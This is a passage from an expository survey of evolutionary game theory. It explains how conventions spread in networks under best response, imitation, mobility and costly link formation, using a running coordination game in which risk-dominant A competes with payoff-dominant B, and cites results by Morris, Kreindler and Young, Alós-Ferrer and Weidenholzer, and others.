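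Morris's network has infinitely many players, each with a limited number of neighbours. A player chooses A if at least a certain share of her neighbours play it, and in the running game that share is 2/5. Suppose everyone plays B except a finite group of A-players. The network's contagion threshold is the largest share at which some such group can convert everyone else. A can therefore spread in the running game if the contagion threshold is at least 2/5.

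| Network | A-players seen from just outside a large group | Contagion threshold | Can A spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 2 neighbours | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Lattice, 4 neighbours | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 3 of 8 | 3/8 | No |
| Lattice, 24 neighbours | 10 of 24 | 5/12 | Yes |
| Row of villages, 4 neighbours | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | No |

A player on the lattice with eight neighbours also meets the people diagonally next to her, and one with 24 meets everyone in the five-by-five square around her. Three A-players out of eight are just too few to make her switch, and ten out of 24 are just enough. In the last row of the table, each village has three people, who meet each other and one person in each of the two neighbouring villages.

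### Why B can never spread this way

No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. The proof counts the links between A-players and B-players. When a B-player switches to A, her links to other B-players join the count and her links to A-players leave it. If people switched only when more than half of their neighbours played A, every switch would lower the count by at least one. A finite starting group has finitely many links to the outside, so only finitely many people could switch, and A could not spread to everyone in an infinite network.

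On the line the count stays at two, so the line just reaches 1/2. A player switches to B only if at least three fifths of their neighbours play it, so B can't spread from a finite group on any network, even though it gives everyone a higher payoff.

### Groups that hold out

A stops spreading when it reaches a group of B-players who mostly meet each other. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if each member has at least a share p of her neighbours inside it. In the running game, B-players keep playing B for ever if each has more than 3/5 of her neighbours in the group. Two adjacent villages meet this condition because they contain three of each villager's four neighbours, whereas a single village contains only two.

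Morris proves that such groups are the only obstacle. If A can't spread, then for any finite group that starts with A, the rest of the population contains an infinite group cohesive enough to resist. On the lattice with four neighbours, everyone on one side of a straight line forms such a group, since each member has at least three neighbours on her own side. A finite group on this lattice always has corners, where a player has at most two neighbours inside the group, so a finite group of B-players surrounded by A-players shrinks.

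This matters if the first A-players are scattered at random instead of forming one group. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that A would then take over the four-neighbour lattice, however thinly the first A-players are scattered. A would not take over the row of villages, because some pairs of adjacent villages would start with everyone playing B and stay that way.

Morris also links contagion to how many people a person can reach in a given number of steps. In 1967 Stanley Milgram estimated that an American had about 500 acquaintances, and found that two Americans chosen at random were typically five steps apart. If nobody's acquaintances overlapped, more than half of the population of 200 million would be within three steps of any one person. If everyone instead stood on a circle and knew the 250 nearest people on each side, the typical distance would be 200,000 steps.

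The contagion threshold is close to 1/2 if the network is fairly uniform and the number of people within k steps of someone grows more slowly than exponentially in k. When a choice reaches many people quickly, they tend to have few links to each other, so few of them see enough A-players to switch. For example, in a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and two subordinates, someone whose superior plays A but whose subordinates don't sees one A-player among three neighbors, which is too few if switching requires nearly half.

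But contagion can occur even when distances are short. Suppose each player has seven neighbours on either side of her on a line, plus one superior and two subordinates who may live far away. The number of people within reach grows exponentially, but the contagion threshold is at least 7/17, or about 0.41, so A can still spread.

The objections of Bergin and Lipman and of Kim and Wong are also somewhat weaker when a choice can spread by contagion. Opolot (2016), in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, keeps the noise fixed and lets the population grow. Such a choice is then selected under many patterns of mistakes, even if dominated choices are added. The mistake rates may differ between states but must not depend on population size.

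### Fast without contagion

A choice can take over quickly even on a network where it isn't contagious. Suppose all the villagers play B and two people in one village play A by mistake. The third person there has two A-players among her four neighbours, and switches to A if she reconsiders before they do. All three then keep playing A because the other two do. Each village can switch like this on its own, so the wait is of order ε⁻² however many villages there are. Once one village has switched, a single mistake in a neighbouring village can be enough to switch it too. Morris credits Young with the general condition, that everyone belongs to some small, close-knit group.

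Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out how the time players take to switch from B to A depends on the network when they use the logit response and the noise η goes to zero. Their method, which comes from the physics of magnets, compares the orders in which players might switch.

We can apply it to the running game using the potential introduced earlier. Each link contributes 3 if it joins two A-players, 2 if it joins two B-players and 0 if it joins an A-player and a B-player, and the network's total is the sum over all links. Compared with all-B, each link between an A-player and a B-player lowers the total by 2, and each link between two A-players raises it by 1. As A spreads, the total first falls and then rises. If players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, the wait grows like exp(D/η), where D is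 the deepest fall along the easiest route from all-B to all-A.

The table shows how far the total has fallen, compared with everyone playing B, when a compact group of A-players reaches a given size. A negative number means the total has risen. The last column is for a network in which everyone has four randomly chosen neighbours, and its figures hold as long as the group contains no closed loops.

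| A-players | Circle, 2 neighbours | Lattice, 4 neighbours | Random network, 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 7 | −2 | 16 | 26 |
| 16 | −11 | 8 | 53 |
| 100 | −95 | −100 | 305 |

On the circle, only the first mistake lowers the total. On the lattice, the total is lowest when seven people play A, and after that the group grows fairly easily. In both cases D doesn't depend on the size of the population. On the random network, the total keeps falling until the group is a large part of the population, so D grows in proportion to N and the wait grows exponentially with N. Montanari and Saberi prove this for random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, provided the bias towards A isn't too strong. In the running game, their condition holds whenever everyone has at least three neighbours.

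The difference between the lattice and the random network comes from how many links lead out of a group. Players on both networks have equally many neighbours, but a square of 100 players on the lattice has 40 links leading out of it, whereas a group of 100 on the random network has about 200. On the lattice, a player's neighbours have other neighbours in common, and these players support each other once they have switched.

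Earlier work on how ideas spread had mostly used epidemic models, as Montanari and Saberi (2010) point out in a later article. Diseases spread fastest through well-connected networks, because one contact may be enough to infect someone. But in a coordination game, a distant link exposes a player to A without giving her enough neighbours playing A to make switching worthwhile.

On small-world networks, which combine a lattice with some random long links, the speed depends on how common the long links are. If they are common enough, the time A takes to spread grows exponentially with the population, as on a random network. If the chance of a link falls quickly with distance, A spreads much as it does on a lattice, but small, tightly connected clusters of players are the last to adopt it. The slowest of these clusters tends to be larger in a larger network, so the time until the last players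 adopt A still grows slowly with population size.

### Uniform matching with noise that stays put

As the noise goes to zero, the wait becomes extremely long on every network, because even one person takes a very long time to make a mistake. "Fast" then means only that the wait doesn't also grow with the population. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, kept the noise fixed instead and found that uniform matching can be fast too.

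They measure the noise by the initial error rate, the probability that a player chooses A when everyone else plays B. Under the logit response, the probability of choosing A rises as A becomes more common, because a player then gives up less payoff by choosing it. The table shows what happens in the running example with a large population and uniform matching.

| Share already playing A | Chance of choosing A, initial error rate 5% | Chance of choosing A, initial error rate 10% |
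|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 16% |
| 20% | 19% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 68% | 63% |

The share of players choosing A grows on average whenever the chance of choosing A exceeds that share. With an initial error rate of 10 per cent, this holds for every share up to one half and beyond. The share passes one half after each player has reconsidered about seven times, whether there are a thousand players or a billion, and ends up at about 95 per cent.

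With an initial error rate of 5 per cent, A's share stalls just below 10 per cent. It starts to grow on its own again only if chance pushes it past 25 per cent, which is extremely rare in a large population. The critical error rate in the running game is about 6 per cent, and Kreindler and Young prove that such a threshold exists in general. Above it, the expected wait stays below a fixed limit however large the population is, and below it the wait grows exponentially with population size. If the initial error rate is at least about 12 per cent, selection is fast however slight A's advantage.

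Just below the critical level, having to rely on luck may make little difference to the wait in a small population. At 5 per cent, it multiplies the wait by only about 3 with 101 players, but by about 75,000 with 1,001 and by nearly 10⁴⁹ with 10,001. For the 101 players, the previous section's formula for vanishing noise, exp(41/η), would give about 10²⁶, because it leaves out the constant factors.

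Kreindler and Young show that the same equations describe a large population in which nobody errs and people have slightly different, lasting tastes. An initial error rate of 10 per cent then means that 10 per cent of people like A enough to choose it even when nobody else does. This reading may make initial rates of 5 or 10 per cent more plausible, since they may sound high for slips.

### A limit that holds on every network

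Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, extended this to networks whose structure we don't know. Suppose everyone has the same number of neighbours and 20 per cent of the population plays A. Then, on average, 20 per cent of a player's neighbours also play A. The network affects only how these A-neighbours are distributed, so some players may have many and others none. Kreindler and Young work out the distribution under which the fewest players would choose A. If A's share would grow even under that distribution, at every level up to one half, it grows on every network of this kind. A similar argument covers networks where some people have more neighbours than others, if we give people with more neighbours more weight when measuring A's share.

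Their condition combines the initial error rate with A's payoff advantage. If mismatched players get nothing, the advantage is how much more two A-players earn than two B-players. In general, it is how much more a player loses by switching from A when the other player stays with A than by switching from B when the other player stays with B. In the running game these losses are 3 and 2, so A has an advantage of 50 per cent, even though two A-players earn less than two B-players.

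If the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent, an advantage above 83 per cent is enough for A to spread quickly on any network without isolated players. At exactly 5 per cent, half of the population adopts A within 80 revisions per player on average if the advantage is 150 per cent, and within 55 if it is 200 per cent. Kreindler and Young give the example of a communication technology twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice once a week and at first choose the best response nine times out of ten, the new technology becomes widespread in less than seven months, whoever is linked to whom.

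The result doesn't cover the running game at 5 per cent, but it does from about 7 per cent. At 10 per cent, their formula gives a wait of at most 63 revisions per player on any network. If two A-players got 3.7 each instead of 3, the advantage would be 85 per cent and the result would apply at 5 per cent too. Every network would then move quickly from a convention in which each player gets 4 to one in which each gets 3.7.

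If the advantage is large enough, the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size, at any fixed noise level. This holds when nobody has more than D neighbours and the advantage exceeds D − 2 (writing 50 per cent as 0.5), because a single A-neighbour then makes A the best response. The running game meets this condition on the circle with one neighbour on each side, but not on networks where people have three neighbours or more.

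The table uses these calculations to compare uniform matching with the circle with k = 1. It gives the expected wait, in revisions per player, until half of the population plays A in the running game.

| Initial error rate | Uniform matching | Circle, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Going to zero | Grows exponentially with N | Doesn't grow with N, but has no limit as errors become rarer |
| 5% | Still grows exponentially with N | At most 22 |
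| 10% | About 7 in a large population | At most 13 |

Ellison's contrast between slow uniform matching and fast local interaction therefore holds when mistakes are very rare. Under the logit response, it holds in large populations up to an initial error rate of about 6 per cent, above which a convention spreads quickly under both.

*Rapid Innovation Diffusion* gives only an upper limit on how long an innovation takes to spread, and in many networks it will spread much faster. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends the limit to several competing innovations and to networks in which influence runs in only one direction, so one person may respond to another who ignores her.

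### The kind of noise also matters

Kreindler and Young's results require players to make a mistake more often when it loses them less payoff, as they do under the logit response and many rules based on random payoff shocks. If all mistakes are equally likely, as Ellison assumed in 1993, a population in which everyone interacts with everyone else still changes convention slowly at much higher noise levels.

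Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) note in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* that, with equal mistake rates, a convention spreads quickly under uniform matching only if mistakes alone can take the population past the threshold. In the running example, people would have to make mistakes more than 40 per cent of the time for this to happen.

Ellison and colleagues also define fast convergence more strictly. The expected time to reach the target from any starting point must stay below a fixed limit as the population grows. The population must also stay close to the target, with the chance of leaving within any fixed period going to zero as the population grows. Without this second requirement, a population that merely passed through A would count as having converged.

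To show that the wait is short, they look for a quantity that falls by at least c per round on average until the population reaches the target, where a round is one revision per player. If the quantity starts at V and can't go below zero, the expected wait is at most V/c rounds. For uniform matching with a 10 per cent initial error rate, the share of B-players is such a quantity. It starts at 1 and falls by at least about 0.05 per round on average until half of the population plays A, so the expected wait is at most about 20 rounds. This is less precise than the earlier figure of seven, but the method needs very little information and also works where we can't follow the average motion.

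The circle is such a case, because the share of A-players there doesn't always rise. If a long stretch of A-players meets a long stretch of B-players, mistakes within the A-stretch can lower the share faster than growth at its ends raises it. The number of people for whom A is the best response still rises, so Ellison and colleagues use a weighted sum of that number and the share of A-players.

They also apply the method to a mixture of local and global interaction. Each player on a circle responds to her two immediate neighbours and to two people drawn at random from the whole population. In the running game, she plays A if at least two of these four do. A group of A-players doesn't spread by contagion here, because someone at its edge has only one A-neighbour, and while A is rare, the two people she samples usually play B. But if people err more than 6.5 per cent of the time, even at equal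 rates, the population quickly moves to A. With an error rate of 10 per cent, more than 85 per cent of people end up playing A.

Random sampling can help A replace B quickly because samples vary, but this can depend on the sample size. In *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium*, Sandholm (2000) studied players who respond to a small random sample of the whole population, with no local interaction. If people in the running game sample two others, seeing one A-player is enough to make them choose A. When 10 per cent of the population plays A, 19 per cent of samples contain at least one A-player, so A's share grows even if nobody makes a mistake. If people sample three others, they need to see two A-players to choose A. Only 2.8 per cent of samples contain that many, so A's share shrinks unless it starts above one half.

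### More than two choices

Noise is less helpful when there are more choices, because it spreads people over all of them. With two choices, people who choose at random play A half of the time, so a slight preference for A gives it a majority. With three choices, people who choose at random play A only a third of the time.

Ellison and colleagues consider games in which players get nothing unless they make the same choice. Under the logit response with uniform matching, too little noise leaves the population stuck at a worse equilibrium, and too much keeps the best choice from gaining a majority. Suppose there are three choices, and coordinating on either of the two worse ones pays 1. Their sufficient condition for fast convergence can then hold at some noise level only if coordinating on the best choice pays more than about 2.6. If the payoffs are close enough together, no noise level avoids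 both problems.

Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, study how long large populations take to get close to any equilibrium, rather than a particular one. They consider games in which players can reach an equilibrium from any combination of choices by changing one at a time, each gaining from her own change. Coordination games have this property. Each role in the game has its own population of N people. From time to time, a person compares her payoff with that of another choice picked at random, and switches if the gain exceeds a random switching cost.

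Even in these games, reaching an equilibrium can take extremely long. Arieli and Young construct a game with three roles and eight strategies in total in which the time needed grows exponentially with N. The equilibria are easy to calculate, so the delay comes from the learning process. When each person's switching cost varies independently, the random differences nearly cancel out in a large population. The population then follows an average path that may never lead to an equilibrium, even though some sequence of individual changes would.

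Shocks that affect many people at once can solve this problem. For example, a breakdown in communications may stop everyone in one group from learning about alternatives, or switching costs may rise for every user of a product. Such shocks slow some people down while others adjust, which lets the population take paths it would not take under the average motion. Arieli and Young prove that if these shocks are varied enough, the wait stays below a fixed limit for all sufficiently large populations.

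## When does learning lead to the better-paying equilibrium?

In most of the models so far, learning leads the players of the running game to A, although everyone would earn more at B, because A does better in a mismatch, where the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets nothing. A's advantage in mismatches matters less if people copy whoever has done best, because a few successful B-players can then make others switch. It also matters less if people can choose their partners, because B-players can then avoid mismatches.

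### Copying a lucky pair

Suppose two people in a population of 100 A-players switch to B by mistake. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, players judge each choice by its average payoff over all possible pairings. Each B-player could meet 98 A-players but only one other B-player. B therefore averages 0.04 and A averages 2.98, so nobody copies B.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, assumed instead that each player meets one randomly chosen partner per round, and that people compare what the two choices actually earned in that round. If two players in an all-A population of 100 choose B by mistake, they have a 1 in 99 chance of meeting each other. If they do, each earns 4 while everyone else earns 3, so everyone who reconsiders copies B. Two mistakes can therefore move the whole population from all-A to all-B.

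Moving back from all-B to all-A is much harder. In the simplified version that Weidenholzer presents, people copy the choice of the most successful player in the population. If any two B-players meet, they earn 4 and people keep copying B. A move back therefore requires at least 50 of the 100 players to choose A by mistake and every remaining B-player to meet an A-player. With exactly 50 mistakes, the chance of such a matching is about 1 in 90 trillion. All-B is the only stochastically stable state in any population of six or more.

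The wait for all-B is also short. If people make mistakes one time in a hundred, both players in a given pair will play B by mistake once in 10,000 rounds. A population of 100 forms 50 pairs per round, so such a pair appears about once in 200 rounds. A larger population forms more pairs, so the wait is shorter.

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's own model, players compare the average that each choice earned in the round, instead of looking for the most successful person. Two mistakes are still enough to reach all-B, and leaving it takes at least 34. But Weidenholzer points out that averaging can lead even the most successful player to abandon her choice. If there are four B-players, and two meet each other while two meet A-players, B averages 2 and A almost 3. A B-player who has just earned 4 then switches to A if she reconsiders.

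### When luck averages out

The argument for B relies on a lucky round moving many people at once. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz examined what happens if people compare averages but reconsider one at a time. A lucky round then adds only one B-player, so B needs more lucky rounds to spread, and these soon become very rare. With ten B-players among 100 people, B earns more than A on average in only about one round in 18,000. B does better in a typical round only once about 60 people play it.

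This luck requires no further mistakes. If we fix the population size and let the mistake rate go to zero, only the number of mistakes matters, and learning still selects B. If we instead fix a low mistake rate and let the population grow, what each choice earns in a round approaches its expected payoff. Miękisz proves that the population then spends nearly all its time close to all-A. The same happens if several people can reconsider in one period but each rarely does. But if everybody reconsiders in every round and mistakes are rare, B keeps its advantage in large populations.

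Luck also matters less when players play more games before reconsidering their strategies. With any fixed number of games per period, learning selects B as mistakes become rare. With infinitely many games, each player earns their average payoff over all possible pairings, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, and learning selects A.

Very small populations can be an exception in the other direction. If an A-player earned 3.9 instead of 2 from meeting a B-player, a single A-player in a population of 40 or fewer players would earn more than the B-players' average, because one B-player would have met her and earned nothing. One mistake could then overturn all-B, while overturning all-A would still take two, so learning would select A. With the running game's payoffs, a single A-player can't out-earn the B-players' average in a population of more than two.

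### Copying one's neighbours

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, put imitators on Ellison's circle, where best-response players end up at A. Each player sees what her 2k neighbours earn and copies the most successful person among them and herself. With k = 1, the average payoffs at a border between a long stretch of A-players and a long stretch of B-players are:

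```
A     A     A     B     B     B
3     3     2.5   2     4     4
```

The A-player at the border sees a B-neighbour earning 2 and an A-neighbour earning 3, so she keeps playing A. The B-player beside her sees another B-player earning 4, so she keeps playing B. If the players chose best responses, A would spread across this border, but because they imitate, the border stays where it is until somebody makes a mistake.

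Learning selects the convention that can survive in the smaller group. Two adjacent A-players among B-players earn 2.5 each, more than the B-players beside them, so they keep playing A. Two adjacent B-players among A-players earn only 2 each and see A-players who earn 2.5, so they switch back. A group of three B-players survives because the one in the middle earns 4. It therefore takes two simultaneous mistakes to start a move towards all-A and three to start a move towards all-B. After that, single mistakes can enlarge either group. Learning selects A because starting a move towards it takes one fewer mistake, and this difference is only one however many players there are.

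With k = 2, the payoffs at the border change:

```
A     A     A     B     B     B
3     2.75  2.5   2     3     4
```

The A-player at the border can now see two people on each side of her. The best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player in view both earn 3, so if she breaks ties at random, she will eventually switch to B. The B-player at the border can see someone who earns 4 from B, so she never switches to A, and the border can move only in B's favour.

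The difference arises because an A-player sees only the people she plays against, and any B-player among them has at least one A-opponent, namely her. If k = 1, that is half of the B-player's opponents, so the B-player can't earn more than 2. If k = 2, it may be only one opponent in four. In general, any B-player she sees can earn at most 4 × (2k−1)/2k, which is 3 for k = 2 and 3.33 for k = 3. The highest-earning A-player she sees earns 3 whatever k is.

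When k is 2 or more, a run of 2k adjacent B-players is enough for B to spread around the whole circle. Overturning all-B therefore requires at least one mistake in every such run. With 101 players and k = 2, that means at least 26 mistakes, while establishing all-B takes at most four. Weidenholzer's general condition for B to win is that the population is larger than 4k², which with 101 players holds for every k from 2 to 5.

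If k reaches 50, everyone meets everyone, payoffs are averages over all pairings, and A wins again. Imitation therefore favours B on this circle when neighbourhoods are neither very small nor very large. The change at the upper end seems gradual. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (2021) reports more than 100,000 simulations of the circle, in which the better-paying equilibrium often prevailed even when the population was too small for the proof to apply. It prevailed less often as the population fell further short.

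### Seeing beyond one's own opponents

People often hear how others are doing without dealing with them directly. In Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and Efficiency*, players still meet only their neighbours but can observe people further away. Suppose k = 1 and each player can see two people on either side. Three adjacent B-players are now enough:

```
A A A B B B A A A
A A B B B B B A A
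A B B B B B B B A
```

The B-player in the middle of the first row earns 4. The A-players beside the group don't play against her, but they can see her, so they copy her. In the next period their neighbours can see a B-player who earns 4, and B keeps spreading. Overturning all-B now takes at least one mistake in every run of three adjacent players, so at least 34 mistakes with 101 players.

An A-player who joins the group by switching to B loses at first. Her average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2 while her outer neighbour still plays A, then rises to 4 when that neighbour also switches. The opposite happens when A spreads under best response, where each switch raises the player's payoff at first but everyone ends up with less. A best-response player would not switch to B while it lowered her payoff, but an imitator does because she doesn't consider whether B would work against her own opponents.

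The result extends to networks of any shape if everyone can see somewhat beyond her own opponents. B wins if the network contains more separate neighbourhoods than there are players in its smallest neighbourhood. B can start to spread once mistakes fill that smallest neighbourhood with B-players, while overturning B requires at least one mistake in each of the separate neighbourhoods. B wins under this condition even if the other choice is ½-dominant.

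If people see only their own opponents, the shape of the network matters more. *Imitation and Efficient Contagion* (2014) finds that networks of dense, sparsely linked clusters tend to resist the spread of the better-paying choice. Morris found that such clusters also resist the spread of A under best response, so they tend to keep whichever convention they already have. *The dynamics of norms and conventions under local interactions and imitation* (Ille, 2014) shows that players on a lattice who copy the most successful person nearby are, under certain conditions, highly likely to settle on the better-paying convention.

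### More than a million simulated populations

These theorems cover separate cases and mostly concern vanishingly rare mistakes. To study the cases in between, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations of imitators on a circle. On the running game's scale, the payoffs were the same except that two A-players earned 2.8 each instead of 3.

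Each simulation had between 20 and 60 players, lasted 200,000 rounds and used a mistake rate between 1 and 10 per cent. The computer drew the number of neighbours and the range of vision at random. In half the simulations, people played all their neighbours in each round, and in the other half they played only a random selection of them. The table shows the time the populations spent at all-B as a share of their time at either convention.

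| | Play all neighbours each round | Play a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| **See further than their neighbours** | 63.9% | 85.5% |
| **Do not see further** | 26.4% | 51.7% |

Populations did better when people could see beyond their neighbours and when they played fewer games per round. The second effect fits the contrast between Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, where each person plays one random partner, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob's, where each person earns the average payoff from playing everyone. More neighbours reduced the time spent at all-B. In populations larger than (2k+1)² where people saw beyond their neighbours, the share of time spent at all-B reached 99.2 per cent, as the theorem for that case predicts.

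Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether everybody reconsidered in every round. But they only simulated cases in which each player reconsidered in at least nine rounds out of ten. They didn't simulate people reconsidering one at a time, and Miękisz found that the prediction can reverse in that case.

The starting point still mattered after 200,000 rounds. Populations that began with a majority of B-players spent 74 per cent of the time at all-B, compared with 37 per cent for those that began with a majority of A-players. The effects of vision and of the number of games remained when the researchers accounted for the starting point.

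Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also describe a result in which imitators with long enough memories reach the better-paying convention even if everyone plays everyone. They also describe Abhimanyu Khan's finding that, when partners are drawn at random from the whole population, A may prevail if people observe very few others, but B is the only long-run prediction if each person observes at least four.

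### A few imitators among best responders

All the players in these models imitate, but in *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations* (Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young, 1997) only some do. Two populations play against each other, and each person knows only a random sample of past play. Most people play a best response to what the other side did, but the rest copy what people on their own side did. In some games with two choices per player, play can then cycle forever, however small the share of imitators.

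The cycles arise in games whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies. Best responders spiral in towards equal shares of heads and tails, but imitators who follow the majority on their own side push the population away again. When heads is slightly more common than tails, most large samples will contain more heads, so nearly all the imitators choose heads. According to *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations* (2000), the population can't settle near such an equilibrium if the equilibrium has at least one side playing each choice half the time and the samples are large enough.

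The running game, by contrast, has two stable equilibria. The same paper shows that when imitators are rare, play ends up close to the stable equilibria, much as it would without them. A few people who copy their own side therefore don't make play cycle, but they don't give B an advantage either.

### Knowing what others earn but not how

People may know that others are doing better without knowing what those others are doing differently. *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* (Block, Fudenberg and Levine, 2019) models this with two large populations, in which everyone plays everyone on the other side. After each round, people learn the highest payoff that anyone on their own side earned, but not which choice earned it. Those who earned about that much are content and repeat their choice. The rest become discontented and try choices at random. Content people also experiment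 by mistake with a small probability, and a few committed people each stick to one choice, so every choice is in use.

Such comparisons don't lead people to B when almost everyone plays A, even though B is where they could earn most. Nobody earns 4, because the committed B-players meet mostly A-players and earn almost nothing, so the A-players have no reason to be discontented. As in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, payoffs are averages over a whole population, so a lucky pair of B-players can't stand out.

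Suppose there are 100 people on each side. If everyone starts at A, about 60 people on one side must play B before B pays better than A for the other side. If everyone starts at B, about 40 must play A before A pays better. Once either threshold is reached, everyone on the other side may become discontented and start searching, which unsettles the first side too. The populations can then settle on either convention without another mistake. The long-run outcome therefore depends only on each convention's radius, the number of mistakes needed to leave it. A is selected because its radius is about 60, while B's is about 40. With more than two conventions, the one with the largest radius is still selected, so there is no need to count trees.

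Block and colleagues also consider people who see which choice earned the most and remember the best choices of recent rounds. If they remember only the last round, the long-run prediction is the same as under best response with inertia, which is again A in the running game. Longer memories help in games where best responses cycle. If people remember enough, play comes close to an equilibrium in nearly every game, even when the only equilibrium is mixed. More information can also favour mixed equilibria over pure ones, whereas people who see only payoffs spend more time at any pure equilibrium than at a mixed one.

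Learning about other people's success isn't enough to help B by itself, but it does help when B-players sometimes meet mostly each other, by luck or because they are neighbours, and others can see how well they do.

### Walking away

B-players can also meet mostly each other by choice. In *Local Conventions* (Ely 2002), people can live in different places and play only against those who live in the same place. When a player reconsiders, she picks the combination of place and action that would have given her the highest average payoff in the previous period. She still plays a best response, but she chooses it from a wider set of options.

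Suppose 100 people all live on one of two islands and play A. One of them moves to the empty island by mistake and plays B there. Alone, she earns less than she did before, but anyone who joins her and plays B will earn 4 instead of 3. If others reconsider before she leaves, they follow her, so a single mistake is enough to move the population to B.

If everyone lives on one island and plays B, someone who moves away and plays A attracts nobody, because joining her would pay only 3. To overturn B, about 40 people on the shared island would have to switch to A by mistake. Since one mistake is enough to move the population from A to B, learning selects B, the better-paying convention, and the wait for it is only of order ε⁻¹.

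On Ellison's circle, an A-player makes her B-neighbours switch because they have to keep playing against her, but in Ely's model they can move away. Ely finds that even as moving becomes ever rarer compared with changing one's action, the share of time that people play B stays above a fixed positive level.

Weidenholzer describes a related result by Jörg Oechssler that doesn't depend on mistakes. People in separate places start with random choices, and if any place settles on B, everyone eventually moves there. Everyone is more likely to end up playing B when there are more places with fewer people in each, because small groups are more likely to start with an unusually large share of B-players. In the running game, a single group of 100 people who each start with A or B at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of settling on B. If the same people start in twenty groups of five, the chance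 that at least one group settles on B is more than 98 per cent.

### When the better island is full

Weidenholzer describes a model by Ahmed Anwar in which each island has a maximum capacity. If people on one island play B and people on the other play A, everyone wants to live on the B-island, but some have to stay on the A-island, and the outcome depends on how many.

With 100 people and a capacity of 70 per island, the less popular island always has at least 30 residents. If both islands play A, about 18 of those 30 have to switch to B by mistake to turn that island into a B-island. More people then move in until it is full. To turn it back, 28 of its 70 residents have to switch to A. The table gives approximate numbers for different capacities.

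| Capacity of each island | Smallest possible group | Mistakes that turn an A-island to B | Mistakes that turn a full B-island to A | Long-run prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 27 | 22 | A on both islands |
| 60 | 40 | 24 | 24 | Dividing line |
| 70 | 30 | 18 | 28 | B on one, A on the other |
| 90 | 10 | 6 | 36 | B on one, A on the other |

A higher capacity helps B in two ways. An island can have fewer residents when it switches to B, and the B-island holds more people once it is full. But B doesn't take over both islands as long as the B-island can't hold everyone. With a capacity of 70, it takes 18 mistakes to switch the remaining A-island to B, but only 12 to switch one of two B-islands to A when it has 30 residents.

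The two conventions can therefore coexist in the long run, which they can't on Ellison's circle. People on the full island earn 4 and people on the other earn 3, although they all follow the same rule. In a similar model by Andreas Blume and Ted Temzelides, people who can move typically earn more than people who can't.

### Paying for each partner

Weidenholzer finds it hard to believe that people would break off all their relationships and form new ones just to play a better equilibrium. They may be more likely to choose their partners individually. In *Network formation and social coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo 2005), each player chooses whom to link to and whether to play A or B, and pays a cost for each link she forms. She must play the same action with all her partners.

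In Weidenholzer's simplified version, people earn payoffs only from the links they pay for, and each link costs κ. If κ is between 0 and 2, an A-player gains from linking to anyone, since she earns 3 − κ from another A-player and 2 − κ from a B-player. A B-player earns 4 − κ from another B-player but would lose κ by linking to an A-player, so she links only to B-players.

If a share q of the others play A, an A-player earns 2 + q − κ per possible partner, and a B-player earns (1−q)(4−κ). The two are equal when

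q = 2/(5−κ).

If links are free, the threshold is the familiar 2/5. It rises with the cost of a link and reaches 1/2 at κ = 1. The table applies this to 101 players.

| Cost of a link | Share of A-players above which A is better | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | All-A |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 45 | 56 | All-A |
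| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 58 | 43 | All-B |
| 2 | 0.67 | 67 | 34 | All-B |

Link costs favour B because B-players can avoid paying for links to A-players. Suppose half of the others play A and a link costs 1.5. An A-player links to everyone and earns an average of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 per possible partner. A B-player links only to the half who play B and nets 2.5 from each, an average of 1.25 per possible partner. If a link costs more than 2, A-players also stop linking to B-players, so A loses its advantage in mismatches.

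Higher link costs lead people to the better equilibrium but don't necessarily make them better off, because everyone pays for links at either convention. With a cost of 1.5, people get 2.5 per link at all-B, less than the 3 they would get at all-A if links were free.

The long-run prediction is also much less useful here than in Ely's model. Moving from all-A to all-B still takes 43 simultaneous mistakes when a link costs 1.5, and that number grows in proportion to the population, as it does under uniform matching.

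Goyal and Vega-Redondo find a cost threshold of this kind under several variations. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Network Formation and Social Coordination*, the threshold remains if both people have to propose a link or if one can refuse it. But Jackson and Watts (1999), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, reach a conclusion less favourable to B. In their model, both partners bear the cost of a link, and people change their links and their actions at separate times. If the cost is low, only A is stochastically stable, but if it is high, both conventions are. Some games also have stable states in which people play an equilibrium that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant.

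Weidenholzer attributes the difference to people choosing actions and links at separate times in Jackson and Watts's model. When people choose both together, nobody switches until enough others have, and then everybody does. When they choose separately, two people who have switched and are linked to each other can form a lasting group, which others join one at a time by mistake. A small group can start a move toward either convention, so neither has a decisive advantage.

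### One good partner or many fair ones

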